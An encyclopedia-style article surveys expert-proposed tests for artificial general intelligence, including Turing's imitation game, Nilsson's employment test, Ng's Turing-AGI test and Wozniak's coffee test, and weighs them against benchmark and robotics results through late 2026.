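# Expert-proposed tests and warning lists for artificial general intelligence, and what became of them

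## What AGI tests and warning lists are for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do the full range of mental tasks that people can do. No instrument can detect it, so since 2005 researchers, engineers and forecasters have published tests and lists of warning signs. The tests describe what a machine would have to do before anyone should call it AGI, and the warning signs are developments that would mean AGI was close. The proposals range from a single sentence about an everyday chore to detailed bets with a named judge, a deadline and money at stake.

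### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could start an arms race that nuclear deterrence would not contain. He defined the AI that would matter in such a race by its usefulness. It would match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in place of people at nearly any stage of industrial or military work, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. It would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

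The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the editors adopted it. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He recalls that the book came out in 2005, though catalogues usually give 2007.

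In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book they edited, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast "general" intelligence with "narrow AI", which they say describes most work in the field. Narrow AI programs show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. An AGI would solve varied problems in varied domains and direct its own activity. Pennachin and Goertzel present this as the original aim of AI research, and say most researchers gave it up because it proved so hard.

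Even within this small circle, the term had more than one meaning. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, Peter Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, and gave little weight to how much a system already knows. Voss's prototype aimed at roughly animal-level cognition and left language and abstract thought for later, whereas Gubrud had been thinking of machines that could replace a factory manager.

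### Why a vague term invites tests

For a long time these differences did little harm. Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas whose details hardly mattered while it was far away. But Toner points out that AI has a jagged profile, far above human level in some areas and below it in others. Such a system can satisfy one definition years before it satisfies the next. If AI had progressed smoothly from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, a single system might have satisfied all the definitions at about the same time.

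In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He argues that generality is separate from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models consume. They disagree about what the term "AGI" requires, which no further benchmark result would settle.

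In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human psychometric testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the comparison shows how much the result can depend on the definition chosen.

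The phrase "human-level" does not remove the difficulty. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in schooling, age, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them with a machine. Aguilera Briones observes that anyone who calls a system better than the average human has chosen, without saying so, which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

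An operational definition makes those choices explicit by specifying what observation would settle whether something is AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. That seems too strong for ordinary language, since words such as "love" and "justice" are useful without a measuring procedure. It is more persuasive for a word that investors, regulators and the parties to a contract may have to act on.

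In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the start of an "AGI era". Specialists quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) rejected the claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that the claim came with no definition, test or threshold.

### Turing's test of 1950

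Alan Turing faced the same difficulty with the word "think" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that looking for the word's meaning in common usage would turn "Can machines think?" into a question for an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and tries to work out from their typed answers which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a man takes the woman's part. This version is closer to what people now call a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing had already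 described a more restricted form of the game at the end of an earlier paper, *Intelligent Machinery*.

Typed answers keep appearance and voice out of the contest and let the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet.

Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Many later writers have taken this forecast for a pass mark, but his criterion is the comparison with the game between a man and a woman. He set no time limit or number of judges for that comparison, so anyone running the test has to choose them, as researchers who have tried it with modern language models have done.

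Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass for a person, which is the main weakness of his test. He compared it to a man pretending to be a machine, who would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. In his sample dialogue, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and gives an answer that is 100 too low. A machine built to win would have good reason to copy such mistakes, although they have nothing to do with ability.

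Pennachin and Goertzel treat the test as sufficient for AGI but not necessary, because they think it unreasonable to expect a program without a human-like body to talk convincingly about ageing or having the flu. Some philosophers deny that it is sufficient. In the best-known example, the Chinese Room argument, John Searle imagines a man who produces good replies in Chinese by following written rules, without ever learning what the replies mean.

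Later authors had another reason to look beyond Turing's test. Typed conversation made the game fair to machines but excluded physical work, and a few minutes of it reveal little about whether a machine could hold a job. The proposals that AGI Society lists beside Turing's include tests set in the workplace, the kitchen and the university.

### Arrival, nearness and danger

Published lists mix tests of whether AGI has arrived, signs that it is near, and signs that it is dangerous. An item that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

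An arrival test should be one that every AGI would pass and no lesser system could. Such a test is useless as a warning because AGI already exists by the time a machine passes, which leaves no lead time (the time between a warning sign and the event it warns of).

A sign that AGI is near has to appear before AGI does. Such a sign is often called a canary, after the birds that miners carried underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people. A canary can be a modest ability, provided that it depends on the same advances AGI would need, but this is hard to know beforehand. Pennachin and Goertzel argue that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into an integrated system. If they are right, a specialised program can have the ability without bringing AGI any closer. Voss judges, for example, that Deep Blue, the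 IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have won if its designers had also made it learn languages and direct air traffic.

Danger depends on what a system can do to people, what it tends to do, and who controls it. Generality may add to the danger, but great harm doesn't require it, and a general system might cause none. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) separates human-level AI from what it calls recursive AI, which would carry out AI research without human scientists and so allow rapid gains in capability. Such a system would matter for safety even if it failed half the items on a human-level test. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that a company's declaration that it has built AGI, on whatever definition, has no implications for safety. That may well be true, but the particular abilities on a warning list may still be worth watching.

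Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, already contained all of this. Its definition of AGI could serve as an arrival test. Its evidence that AGI was near was the growth of computing power, which Gubrud expected to equal the human brain, for the same cost, within a few decades. Its main subject was the danger of a war machine that runs itself and obeys orders without delay or resistance. The paper also predicted that AI would probably develop in varied and unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. This is a problem for any arrival test, because the danger could then come without a clear moment of arrival.

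### Four verdicts

Any published item, whatever its purpose, can receive one of four verdicts. An item is met if a public result satisfies it as its author wrote it. It is disputed if a result satisfies part of it, or one reading of it, and informed people disagree. It is open if no public result satisfies it but one still could. It has lapsed if the prize, clause or judge that would have settled it is gone, or if its author has stopped using it.

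Small changes in wording can change the verdict on an item. In an invented example, the item is "AI can complete a household's tax return and assemble a flat-pack bookcase," and the public record holds two results: one company's language model completed 98 of 100 tax returns without error, and another company's robot assembled the bookcase in 16 of 20 attempts.

| Wording of the invented item | Verdict | Reason |
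|---|---|---|
| AI can do both tasks | Met | Each task has a public success, and the wording allows two systems |
| AI can reliably do both tasks | Disputed | The robot fails one time in five, which some people would call reliable and others would not |
| AI can do each task in at least 95 per cent of attempts | Open | The robot manages 80 per cent, and a better one could still succeed |
| One AI system can do both tasks | Open | No single system has done both |
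| One AI system does both tasks before a named panel, for a prize | Lapsed, if the sponsor withdraws the prize | No one is left to judge an attempt |

The machines are the same in every row.

Real systems show equally large effects. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a required success rate of 50 per cent, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Astra would therefore meet an item requiring that a system "can" work independently for a full working day, but not one requiring that it "reliably can", even if "reliably" meant a fairly mild 80 per cent.

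Whether an item requires one system to meet every criterion or accepts results from any system matters just as much. Within days of Brockman's remark, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society cautions against crediting Astra with the other model's work. The two models' achievements can be counted together for an item that says "AI can", but not for one that requires a unified system, meaning a single system that meets every criterion by itself.

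Test scores can also depend on the testing conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If an item set a pass mark of 90 per cent without specifying the software, people would dispute whether Astra had passed.

To prevent such arguments, wagers and forecast questions have resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling them, and an adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a result meets those conditions. Most tests and warning lists have neither, so they have to be judged by their published wording, even when the author plainly meant something harder. A stunt will sometimes pass, but the alternative is to let authors raise the standard after they have seen the result.

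## Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's test with what he called the employment test. He described it in an *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". To pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans." Nilsson would measure progress towards human-level AI, his term for roughly what others call AGI, by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the article's central passage.

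Nilsson gave 22 job titles from America's Job Bank as examples. According to the slides of his later lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), the bank held more than 1,500. The examples include computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counselor, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. About eight of the 22 consist mainly of manual work. Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

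### Why jobs instead of conversation

Nilsson reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, and that jobs include a large number of these things. Unlike Turing's game, an employment test also doesn't reward a machine for copying human mistakes, since arithmetic errors wouldn't help a program keep a company's accounts.

Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers in Florida, objected to aiming for human-level AI. Nilsson (2010) reports their reasons in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field: programs already outperform people in many areas, aircraft fly without mimicking birds, and there is no shortage of humans. He replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would keep building models of the mind in order to understand it. His reply explains why people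 will keep pursuing human-level AI, but it does not quite answer the objection to using human jobs as the measure, under which an ability that no employer pays for adds nothing to a machine's score.

A machine passes for a single job if it does the job "acceptably". Nilsson did not define the word or say who should judge. The natural reading is the standard an employer applies to ordinary staff, which is lower than the standard set by the best person in the trade. In the book, Nilsson describes the goal as knowing how to build machines that can do what "we now pay humans to do". A job therefore counts as soon as a machine can do it, even if no employer has bought one.

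Nilsson set no overall pass mark either. His reply to the sceptics implies that a human-level system would do all the jobs. In the article's abstract he sets a lower standard, writing that human-level AI would imply that most of the *tasks* people perform for pay could be automated.

### Habile systems

Nilsson argues for reaching this goal with general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than with a separate program for every occupation. Such a system would begin with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. He makes this argument in his abstract, which *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes in full.

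The idea was ten years old by then. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, had predicted programs of general competence that would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. He called systems that could learn to use such tools "habile", meaning skilful. In 1996 he turned the idea into a challenge to build a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building. The occupants could give it any task they might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and it would have to work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Its builders could not foresee every request, so it would have to learn some tasks on the job.

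Adams and colleagues, a group of 12 researchers including Ben Goertzel, adopted Nilsson's goal for AGI research as a whole. They thought a detailed measure of general intelligence was practically impossible, and that a pragmatic, high-level goal was the best they could agree on. Their contrasting example was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson's technology into insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming, which they compared to brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

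Nilsson recommended teachability as a way to pass the test but did not require it. The test is worded in terms of jobs that "machines" can do, so 1,500 narrow programs would satisfy it, just as one unified system would.

### Counting by job, by task and by wages

The score depends heavily on whether jobs or tasks are counted. Suppose a town employs people in five of Nilsson's occupations, and each occupation consists of ten tasks that take up equal shares of the working day.

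| Occupation | Tasks machines can do acceptably | Whole job? | Yearly wages | Wages for those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | 10 of 10 | Yes | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Computer programmer | 9 of 10 | No | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| Paralegal | 8 of 10 | No | $1 million | $0.8 million |
| Dishwasher | 2 of 10 | No | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Home health aide | 1 of 10 | No | $5 million | $0.5 million |
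| Total | 30 of 50 | 1 of 5 | $10 million | $3.9 million |

In the town, machines can do 20 per cent of the jobs, 60 per cent of the tasks, and work that earns 39 per cent of the wages. This meets the "most of the tasks" wording in Nilsson's abstract, but he measures progress by the fraction of jobs, and by that measure the town is only a fifth of the way to passing.

The count by job is the strictest because one missing task disqualifies an occupation. It also moves in jumps. If machines mastered the programmer's tenth task, the score by job would rise from 20 to 40 per cent, while the score by task would rise only from 60 to 62 per cent and the score by wages from 39 to 41. Nilsson's fraction can therefore stay low while machines improve a great deal, which makes it a poor early warning.

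Real occupations have the same structure. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes the work of an accountant, teacher or nurse as a bundle of activities, some much better suited to a given technology than others. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) have begun to measure AI performance by task. They collected more than 17,000 evaluations, made by people who do the jobs, covering more than 3,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found little evidence that AI ability arrives in "crashing waves", or sudden surges over small sets of tasks. If ability instead rises gradually across most tasks, many occupations could come close to full automation at about the same time, and the count by job would climb steeply after a long flat stretch.

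### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Nobody has scored an AI system on Nilsson's full list of jobs. The closest modern measurements are two benchmarks from autumn 2025, and their results differ widely.

OpenAI built GDPval from the work of 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, each requiring a work product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in just under half the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.4 did so in 83 per cent.

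The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to fit a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

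The best rate at launch was 2.5 per cent, which *Remote Labor Index*, the paper introducing the benchmark, describes as near the floor. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results of a July 2026 update: 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent (38 of 240 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5 slightly higher that month, at 16.1 per cent. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest systems of late 2026 would probably score higher.

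GPT-5.5 completed only one in 16 freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, although the older GPT-5.4 had equalled or beaten experts in five out of every six GDPval comparisons. The kind of work explains this gap better than the length of the projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the human working time rose. Models still fail at some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce well. The Remote Labor Index has more 3D design, architecture, video and audio, where an agent has to operate graphical software and check the result by eye or ear.

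A freelance project also has to succeed as a whole. In one architectural commission, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it should have used was crude and misshapen. A GDPval task usually ends in a more limited product, with fewer components that could spoil the rest.

The test set-up for the Remote Labor Index comes close to Nilsson's habile system. Each model works for up to 24 hours on a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises the drafts. The same model attempts the ring, advertisement and bathroom projects without being reprogrammed between them. The budget for each attempt was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, well below the average price of a project.

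Both benchmarks still measure only part of what a job involves. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed them for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply the full automation of digital professions. An employee also has to find out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and correct earlier mistakes. Neither benchmark includes manual work such as dishwashing or roofing.

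The results also show that "acceptably" is hard to judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its overall results for four earlier models matched those of human judges. The AI judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of the projects, nearly three times the human figure. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it could not reliably operate the software needed to inspect the work, a task at which the AI workers were also weakest.

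### Layoffs and employment

Employment figures record what employers have done rather than what machines can do, so they don't directly measure Nilsson's fraction. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, for example, counts the US job cuts that employers attribute to AI. This count depends on the reasons companies give, and a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace people with software and give another reason.

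Layoff counts also leave out people whom companies never hired. Comparing employment with its earlier trend would include them, but the size of any gap depends on assuming that the trend would have continued. Higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring could also have changed it.

Even a perfect count of jobs lost to AI would not give Nilsson's fraction. An employer can cut staff when a machine does half their tasks, if the remaining workers can absorb the other half. Employment can also grow while machines take over much of the work, because cheaper services attract more customers. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gives an example. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had put the probability of computerisation at 97 per cent or more for a group of occupations in fields such as payroll and tax preparation. Over the next seven years,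 US employment in the group grew by 19 per cent.

### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, another Stanford computer scientist, once led the STAIR robot project, which Nilsson says was working directly towards his office-robot challenge. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, January 2026) proposes a successor to Turing's test that is, in effect, also a successor to Nilsson's.

In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", the subject, either a machine or a skilled human, works through a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and reveals nothing about it in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

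Like Turing's test, Ng's uses a judge, because AI developers end up tuning their systems, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. Ng dropped the deception, which had required programs to simulate typing errors to fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran a version of Turing's test. He also hopes that if every AI system publicly failed his test, some of the hype around AGI would subside.

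Ng's test examines whether a machine can learn a new job from ordinary instruction, which Nilsson wanted but did not require. It also sets a higher standard, that of a skilled human rather than acceptable work. But it drops manual labour and doesn't specify the number of judges or jobs. One lenient judge who chose call-centre work could pass a system that does little else well, whereas fifty demanding judges would be testing nearly all the desk jobs on Nilsson's list. The test is open, and anyone who runs it will have to settle these numbers first.

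### Objections to the employment test

One difficulty is that jobs change as new tools arrive. Nilsson's phrase "jobs ordinarily performed by humans" doesn't specify a date. If the list is always the current one, every job that machines take over drops off it, and the score could stay near zero even as machines did more of the world's work. Fixing the list at 2005 would prevent this, but a job title can stay the same while the work changes. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose jobs both seemed destined for obsolescence 40 years ago but then changed in different ways. They argue that AI will reshape the value of human expertise and not simply eliminate jobs. A fair version of the test would therefore have to fix the tasks as well as the titles, perhaps with a dated edition of O*NET, and would become less relevant to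 the economy every year.

Law and custom can also keep a capable machine out of a job. A state may license only human counsellors, and a court may require a person to sign a filing. Nilsson's wording covers most such cases because the test depends on what machines can do, not on what they are allowed to do. It works less well where a human presence is part of the service. If a couple wants a marriage counsellor who has personally been through a quarrel, better advice will not make a machine acceptable to them, and it is unclear whether that should count against the machine's intelligence.

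Physical work raises the opposite worry, that the test demands too much. A system could match people in every mental task and still fail as a roofer's helper because it lacks good hands. That failure would not count if AGI is defined by the full range of *mental* tasks. But Nilsson meant all paid work, including unskilled labour, and much of what makes such work hard for machines is perception and judgement, not strength. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving vehicles as the notable exception. Even the job of "maid and housekeeping cleaner" in the sample involves far more than making coffee, which Steve Wozniak later proposed as a test by itself.

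In his office-robot challenge, Nilsson limited the tasks to those that suited the robot's sensors and limbs. One possible compromise is to limit the employment test in the same way, so that a system without a body would be excused from manual jobs. This would be a more reasonable test of mental ability, but it would differ from the one Nilsson published.

### Verdict

The employment test remains open, because no public result shows machines doing all the jobs on Nilsson's list, or even most. If machines could already do every job in his sample of 22 except the eight or so manual ones, they would score about 64 per cent. The Remote Labor Index suggests that they are well short of that even in remote work. The weaker wording in his abstract, "most of the tasks", is also open if manual work is included. Whether machines can do most desk tasks is disputed, because GDPval supports the claim and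 the Remote Labor Index does not.

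## Wozniak's coffee test

In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make a cup of coffee. AGI researchers turned the prediction into a test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. Making coffee would be a tiny part of a housekeeper's job on Nilsson's list, but it combines physical work with improvisation, which neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures.

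### From prediction to test

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a Californian institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, traces the remark to "Three Minutes with Steve Wozniak", published in the magazine PC World on 19 July 2007. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post of 23 July, supports that date, as it quotes Wozniak at length from an interview with the Brazilian magazine IDG Now that had appeared in English. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) instead cites a 2010 Fast Company article, but that gives a later version, more like a test, in which the machine has to go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make the coffee.

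Asked in 2007 whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, Wozniak said he expected each robot to master a single task, and added that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He reasoned that the chore draws on 10 or 20 years of learning, including how to walk through a house, take a wrong turn, go back and recognise what might be a coffee machine. He thought a machine would have to learn all this as people do, because nobody could program it. Charcoal Design replied that this did not follow, since Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess without learning the game the way Kasparov had. Wozniak later treated the task as a goal and, according to Assembly Magazine, challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup.

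Ben Goertzel and the engineer Itamar Arel brought the idea into AGI research at a meeting they organised at the University of Tennessee. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded narrow program could not. One of them proposed "the Wozniak Test" and described it in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. Goertzel's shorter wording, which MIRI quotes, is to "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee". This includes identifying the coffee machine, working out what its buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet.

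The two versions differ in what a pass would mean. In the Foresight account, the task is a *pons asinorum*, a first obstacle that any AGI with a body should be able to get over, which leaves open how much more an AGI would need. MIRI goes further and suggests that a robot that passed should perhaps count as generally intelligent. The weaker reading is easier to defend. According to the Foresight account, a 10-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice, but a robot that could do the same might have few of the child's other skills.

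### What the robot has to do

In the Foresight version, the robot starts outside the front door. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

| Step | What can go wrong | Abilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the house | It is the wrong door, or nobody wants the robot inside | Speech and social judgement |
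| Find the kitchen | A pet or a chair is in the way, or the householder only points | Navigation without a map, reading gestures |
| Find the machine, coffee and mug | The coffee is in an unlabelled jar behind a closed door | Recognising new objects, searching, common sense |
| Work the machine | The buttons are unfamiliar, or a part is missing | Working out how a device functions, fine control by sight and touch |
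| Serve the coffee in another room | The householder wants less milk, or has moved | Conversation, carrying hot liquid, remembering the way |

According to the Foresight account, coordinating these abilities is harder than any one of them. In most AI research someone has already defined the problem, but in the coffee test the robot has to discover the problems as well as solve them.

According to the same account, cheating would not be worth the effort. Builders could store a description of every coffee maker on the market, but they could not program the movements for every combination of worktop, tin and pot. Anyone who wanted only coffee would do better to build a coffee maker into the robot. The most practical way to pass would therefore be to build a robot that can learn any similar chore.

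That argument looks weaker now that companies pay people to teach robots one chore at a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who produces training data by steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee, sometimes for eight hours a day. With enough of this data from different homes, a robot might pass the coffee test and still be unable to make a bed. Similarly, MIRI notes that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken Google's driverless car for AGI, without guessing that Google would first map nearly every road in precise detail.

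### Robots that make coffee

A robotic arm at the University of Edinburgh has come closest to passing the test in a published experiment. In *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*, Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025) connected the arm to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. A person asks for a drink in ordinary words. GPT-4 receives the request with an image of the scene, divides the job into smaller tasks, looks up similar movements in a library of examples and writes code for the arm. The system uses a camera and a force sensor to correct the arm's movements as it works.

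According to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), the arm searches for a mug, works out how to open unfamiliar kinds of drawers, and mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, all without anyone steering it. It can adjust if someone moves the mug.

This demonstration covers much of the middle of the test but very little of the beginning or end. The arm does not travel, so it never has to enter a house or find the kitchen. The researchers had aligned its camera with its base beforehand, and their library already contained pouring, scooping and opening doors. The robot used no coffee machine, so it had no buttons to work out. *Enabling robots to follow abstract instructions and complete complex dynamic tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported a pouring error of about 5 grams in every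 100, which increased when the arm tipped the kettle faster. The vision system also sometimes confused objects of similar shape. The team presents making the coffee as a demonstration of its method, which is weaker evidence than a success rate over many kitchens.

A humanoid robot described in *Being-0* (2025) attempts some of the steps that the Edinburgh arm leaves out. In one example, it starts in a robotics laboratory with a cup in its hand, searches for a coffee machine, walks up to it and puts the cup in place. After each move, a model that interprets images decides whether the machine is in view and what to do next. Unlike in Wozniak's test, the robot is in a workplace, already has the cup and has no householder to deal with.

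Companies have shown smoother performances. Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, has filmed its wheeled robot Memo making espresso. In January 2026, Figure released a video of a humanoid running its Helix 02 software while emptying and refilling a dishwasher. Figure says no person was steering it. A film of one good run doesn't show how often the robot succeeds, and neither film shows a robot entering a stranger's home and coping with whatever it finds there.

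In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a broader set of chores, the "Humanoid Olympics", which included washing a greasy pan and turning a sock the right way out. Robots managed several of them within months, sooner than Holson had expected. The company Physical Intelligence, which was responsible for much of this progress, first trained its model on the individual tasks. Its success is good evidence that robots can now learn a specified chore quickly, but the coffee test requires a robot to work in a kitchen it hasn't been prepared for.

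### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence had studied that question separately. *π0.5* (2025) reports trials of a model that controls a robot directly from camera images and instructions. The researchers tested two types of robot in three real homes that were not in the training data. In each home, the robots consistently succeeded at putting items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. However, most of the measured comparisons took place in mock rooms, and moving a dish to a sink doesn't require using an unfamiliar appliance.

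The success rates in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) are more sobering. The researchers gave four models objects they had never seen, in random positions, with 50 trials for each task. The best model, π0, which is π0.5's predecessor, succeeded in 81 per cent of trials at cleaning a dish, 73 per cent at putting a sponge in a pot and 37 per cent at unzipping a bag. None of the other three exceeded 13 per cent on any of these tasks. (Odd percentages cannot come from 50 trials with a simple pass or fail, so the scoring must have been slightly more complicated.)

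Success rates fall quickly when a chore has several parts. If π0 had to complete those three tasks in a row, and success at one did not affect the next, it would finish about 22 per cent of the time. A robot that was 95 per cent reliable at each of ten steps would finish only about 60 per cent of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again.

Newer systems are probably better. *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), a Polish news report from Spider's Web, says that Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and that a robot using it succeeded 91 per cent of the time in real interiors it had never encountered. This result weakens the idea that an unfamiliar house is in itself too difficult for a robot, though it is not a score on the coffee test.

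### The state of household robots in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no company or laboratory appears to have published an attempt at the full test in an unfamiliar home. The closest thing is a Tau Robotics video of a humanoid robot cooking a burger from start to finish and then cleaning up, in one continuous take (Edwards, 2026, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*). Tau sped up the footage to as much as four times real speed.

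A continuous take prevents splicing together several attempts, but a person could still be controlling the robot remotely. In August a San Francisco woman tried Tau's humanoid housekeeper, which costs $30 an hour, and thought it did a solid job. According to De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, a human operator was steering it from elsewhere. In that case, the operator supplies the intelligence that the coffee test is supposed to measure. For the same reason, a commercial cleaning service such as the one in Frandino (2026), *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, is evidence of autonomy only if the operator's part in the work is known.

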